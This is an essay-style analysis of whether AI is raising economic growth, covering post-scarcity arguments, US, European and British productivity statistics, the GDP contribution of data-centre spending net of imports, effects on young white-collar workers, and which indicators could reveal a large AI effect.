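People who expect the end of scarcity can reply that most of what we call scarcity today is ordinary poverty, which matters far more than missing out on the best view in town. Khosla notes that 40% of Americans couldn't cover an unexpected expense of $400. He also cites a Lancet study from about 20 years earlier, which found that better primary care could prevent 63% of child deaths in the 42 countries where most of them occurred, or about six million deaths a year.

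Scarce land wouldn't necessarily cancel the gain either. Suppose a family earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,000 of it on rent. If everyone's income rose tenfold and people bid up rents on the same homes tenfold too, the family would pay $10,000 in rent and have $20,000 left for everything else, compared with $2,000 before. If food, clothes, travel and medicine hadn't become more expensive, it could buy ten times as much of them while living in the same flat.

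This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks positional goods make further growth pointless. It doesn't support the full post-scarcity claim, because the family would still need $10,000 a month to keep its flat, and people with less would have to live somewhere worse. British people in 2011 could afford nearly everything that a family in 1931 had to go without, but they still worried about rent and the cost of care. The reply also depends on every family's income rising with the average.

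A tenfold rise in income doesn't require explosive growth either. It takes 47 years at 5% a year and about nine years at 30%. For somebody who is 60 and poor today, that 38-year difference could matter more than whether scarcity ends completely.

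## What the economic data show so far

US output was 2.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and euro area output was 1.3% higher, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). Both rates are ordinary. Output per hour worked is a better indicator of AI's effects, since it doesn't rise just because more people have jobs.

### US output per hour

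Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That equals a rise of about 1.2% within the quarter. The 2.4% increase over the previous 12 months is a steadier measure.

Quarterly figures are unreliable. The bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. Inventories, or goods produced but not yet sold, contributed most to the change from the previous quarter in that estimate (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Swings in inventories often reverse.

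The table compares recent growth with earlier periods. The rows for 1996–2004 and 2023–2026 come from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) and cover a slightly different group of businesses.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3% |
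| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

Growth of 2.4% is almost a percentage point above the pre-pandemic rate of 1.5%, but only slightly above the average since 1947. Crediting AI with the whole increase assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at 1.5%.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the data show the United States entering the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve, in which firms start to benefit from their earlier reorganisation.

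### Working harder or working better

A bakery that runs its ovens for an extra shift gets more bread from each oven without improving how it bakes. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) tries to remove this effect by estimating how hard firms are working their people and equipment. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unadjusted TFP grew by 1.1%, while adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%.

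The same data allow a rough breakdown of the growth in output per hour over that year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More or better equipment per hour, and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| People and equipment working harder | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

By these figures, firms did not get more output from the same amount of work and equipment. AI could still account for some of the first row, because the chips in a data centre count as equipment.

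The adjustment is imprecise, though, because economists can't observe effort directly and have to infer it. Adjusted estimates show TFP falling at an annual rate of more than 2% in both of the first two quarters of 2026, but American firms are unlikely to have become less efficient that quickly. Frey cites the San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure for growth of only 0.2% in the year to late 2025. He calls this labour productivity, but the adjusted series is for TFP, so it shouldn't be compared with the figures for output per hour.

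Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence yet of a lasting acceleration in two well-known productivity measures. They add that the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity surged later that decade, and call this a reason for "cautious optimism". The 1990s precedent is a fair reason not to dismiss AI because of one weak year, but a single case can't show how often mixed signals lead to a boom.

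### Europe and Britain

Output per hour in the European Union rose by 1.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half the US rate. Output per worker rose most in Estonia, by 5.7%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU productivity growth accelerates as Estonia leads with sharpest gains in years* (2026). But Estonian GDP grew by only 2.9%, while employment fell by 2.7%. Productivity can rise sharply when people lose their jobs, particularly if the least productive firms close first.

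British output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, as output grew by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5% (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, *Q3 2026*, 2026). Administrative services, information and communication, and professional services contributed most to GDP growth in the latest quarter. One would expect AI to help these industries early, and McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI adoption may explain part of Britain's good performance, though nobody has shown that it does.

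Britain had also just changed how it counts hours. Output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 level by the new method and 3.4% above it by the old one, or about 1.2% and 0.5% a year. The gap between these annual rates is ten times as large as Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly effect.

### Growth from building AI

Data centres can raise GDP before anybody uses the AI that runs in them, because building them counts as production. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), the United States now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) calculates that, if current plans go ahead, the buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railway or electrification booms.

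Furman finds that data-centre spending above its 2015–2022 trend had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy with and without this extra spending. The spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

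If an American company buys $1 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and GDP stays the same. Counting the investment but not the imports therefore greatly overstates AI's contribution to US growth.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for land, buildings and power infrastructure. Furman assumes that imports account for about 90% of spending on computers and 10% of spending on construction. With those shares, the $5.5 billion of equipment adds only about $0.5 billion to US GDP, while the other $2.7 billion adds about $2.5 billion. Furman puts the imported share of the whole buildout at 75%, higher than for this campus, because equipment makes up more of the total.

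Rising share prices have had about as much effect as the building work. People spend about 2.7 cents of each dollar their shares gain, according to an estimate cited in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Including the stock market boom doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP. The extra spending began in mid-2024, so this amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

The true effect may be larger. Furman warns on his project page *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its builders used data from calmer times to estimate it. But AI may also be taking money from other projects. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy*, argues that the AI sector's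 demand for capital makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else.

Building also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. Furman calculates that if the boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after.

### Growth from using AI

Furman's figures don't include any gain from using AI at work. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

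Economists on the Federal Reserve's staff reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on investment, prices, jobs and productivity. They find that AI use is growing fast, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on national productivity appears small, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. They still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the agents that firms adopted later that year.

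So far AI has had a clearer effect on prices. Memory chips and other things that data centres need have become more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues report that these increases, along with higher software prices, have raised overall inflation. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), finds that the higher costs are now reaching buyers of consumer electronics. A family can therefore pay more for a laptop because of AI before AI has made anything else cheaper. The price increases also show how quickly demand for AI can exceed what factories are able to supply, which is a problem for any forecast in which the capital stock grows by half in a few years.

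### How a 14% gain disappears

Experiments on individual tasks often find much larger effects than these, such as the 14% productivity gain for customer-support workers with an AI assistant.

If customer support makes up 2% of a country's work and every support worker gets the 14% gain, national output rises by 0.28%. If firms take five years to introduce the assistant, that adds about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its third-quarter estimate by 1.3 points within weeks, over 20 times as much.

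Even the 0.28% may take a while to appear. If a company answers calls 14% faster but receives no more of them, it needs about 12% fewer staff, and national output rises only when the people it no longer needs produce something else. If they spend six months looking for work, output doesn't rise during that time. If the company keeps them on and they take longer breaks, the time they save never shows up in GDP.

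To raise growth by one percentage point a year, AI would have to raise productivity by 14% in a further 7% of the country's work every year, or by much more in a smaller share. An agent that does a whole job by itself might make the few remaining staff ten times as productive, but the experiments with assistants provide little evidence about that case.

### Missing jobs and young workers

In February, Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year. But the labour force had hardly grown either. With few extra people looking for work, an economy can create almost no jobs without unemployment rising, whether or not firms use AI.

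More detailed data are needed to separate AI's effects from those of other causes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, while older workers in the most exposed occupations had done much better.

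The economists control for changes at each employer, so a company that cut all its hiring because of poor sales would not produce the result. They can't rule out causes that specifically affected young people in exposed occupations. For example, technology companies hired far too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then stopped. A relative fall of 13% also doesn't mean that 13% of young workers lost their jobs, since employment in the comparison group may have grown.

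In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US made a much broader estimate, which Axios reported under the title *1m+ missing jobs*. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as one possible cause.

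An estimate of this kind depends heavily on the assumed trend. If there were 60 million white-collar jobs in 2019, setting the trend a third of a percentage point a year too high would create a gap of about 1.5 million jobs after seven years, even if nothing unusual had happened. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganised around AI. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more likely explanations for its early stages.

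The payroll study is therefore better evidence that AI has affected some jobs, while the Burning Glass estimate is a better guide to how many people may be having trouble finding white-collar work for any reason. The two are consistent in one respect, since young people suffer most when firms stop hiring rather than dismiss staff, as they are the ones applying. Carollo and colleagues likewise find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

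Even if AI were doing the work of all 1.5 million missing employees, US output per worker would rise by only about 1%, because the country has about 160 million jobs. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which could be hard to see in the productivity figures even though the change would be painful for a generation of graduates.

### How long it takes to detect an effect

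Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so a small change in its average takes a long time to show. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of s, and AI adds Δ percentage points a year, the effect becomes twice as large as the typical error in the average after about

n = (2s/Δ)²

years. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a round number chosen for illustration.

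| Estimate of AI's effect | Extra growth per year | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 1,800 |
| Aghion and Bunel, lower figure | 0.68 points | 19 |
| McCrory | 1.8 points | 3 |
| Enough to raise growth from 2% to 10% | 8 points | Less than 1 |

National statistics could therefore never confirm Acemoglu's estimate, but they would reveal explosive growth almost at once, and they show that it has not begun. McCrory's estimate falls between these two cases. If AI were already adding the 1.8 points McCrory estimates to a normal rate of 1.5%, output per hour would be growing by 3.3% a year instead of the actual 2.4%.

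The formula also makes the data look more informative than they are, because it treats the rate at which productivity would have grown without AI as known. The two obvious choices for that rate, 1.5% and 2.2%, differ by as much as the entire effect Aghion and Bunel estimate.

A low figure today is even weaker evidence about later years. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year. In five years, it will add 3.2 points if its contribution doubles every year, but still only 0.1 if its contribution stays the same. This year's GDP would not show which path the economy was on, and spending on reorganisation that the national accounts miss would make the two even harder to distinguish.

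### Figures that would separate the two paths

Other statistics should move earlier than total productivity, or in a way that is harder to explain without AI.

| Series | If the effect stays modest | If a very large effect is beginning | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Drifts slowly | Falls steeply for years | 52.7% in US business, the lowest since 1947 |
| Spending on AI and computing in law, finance and other industries that use it | Stays a small part of costs | Rises quickly, while payroll shrinks as a part of costs | Most firms use AI lightly or not at all |
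| Long-term real interest rates | Stay near normal | Rise, even for loans far in the future | No sign that investors expect 30% growth |
| Productivity outside software and office work | Hardly changes | Speeds up in factories, building and care | US manufacturing down 0.1% in a year |
| Adjusted TFP | Stays near its usual rate | Rises well above it for several years | Down 0.4% in the year to mid-2026 |

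The labour share is the most interesting of these at the moment. Definitions differ, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 52.7% isn't comparable with the 60% that economists often use for the whole country. The direction of the share matters more than its level. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.4% while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. If the prices businesses charge rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share fell by nearly one percentage point.

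A fall of one point a year for a decade would resemble the start of the change in England's land rents two centuries ago, when the economy came to depend less on land, but a single year of data can't establish such a trend. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose 18.7% over the same year, though profits can also rise because firms face less competition or demand is unusually strong.

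Industry figures would help to separate these explanations, but they can miss a shift from labor to capital when firms rent AI. A law firm that replaces its junior staff with AI will usually rent it from a technology company. The payment counts as a purchased service, so the extra capital income appears in the technology industry rather than in law. Capital's share of income in law could then stay flat even if machines took over half the work. To correct for this, statisticians would have to add what each industry spends on AI services to what it pays for its own equipment.

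Another reason interest rates are ambiguous is that a construction boom raises them by itself, since companies borrow to pay for data centres. The Federal Reserve may raise them further to control inflation. Both effects should fade once the building slows. A rise in the rates that investors expect for the late 2030s would be better evidence that they think the whole economy will grow much faster.

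Productivity gains that spread across industries may be the strongest sign that AI is having a large economic effect. Electric motors eventually sped up productivity growth in nearly every branch of American manufacturing. Today output per hour in US manufacturing is slightly lower than a year ago, and it has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019. Gains confined to software and office work would fit either a modest effect or the first few years of a large one. Several years of rapid productivity growth in factories, on building sites and in hospitals would be very difficult to reconcile with a modest effect, because people there still do most of the work that is hardest for AI.
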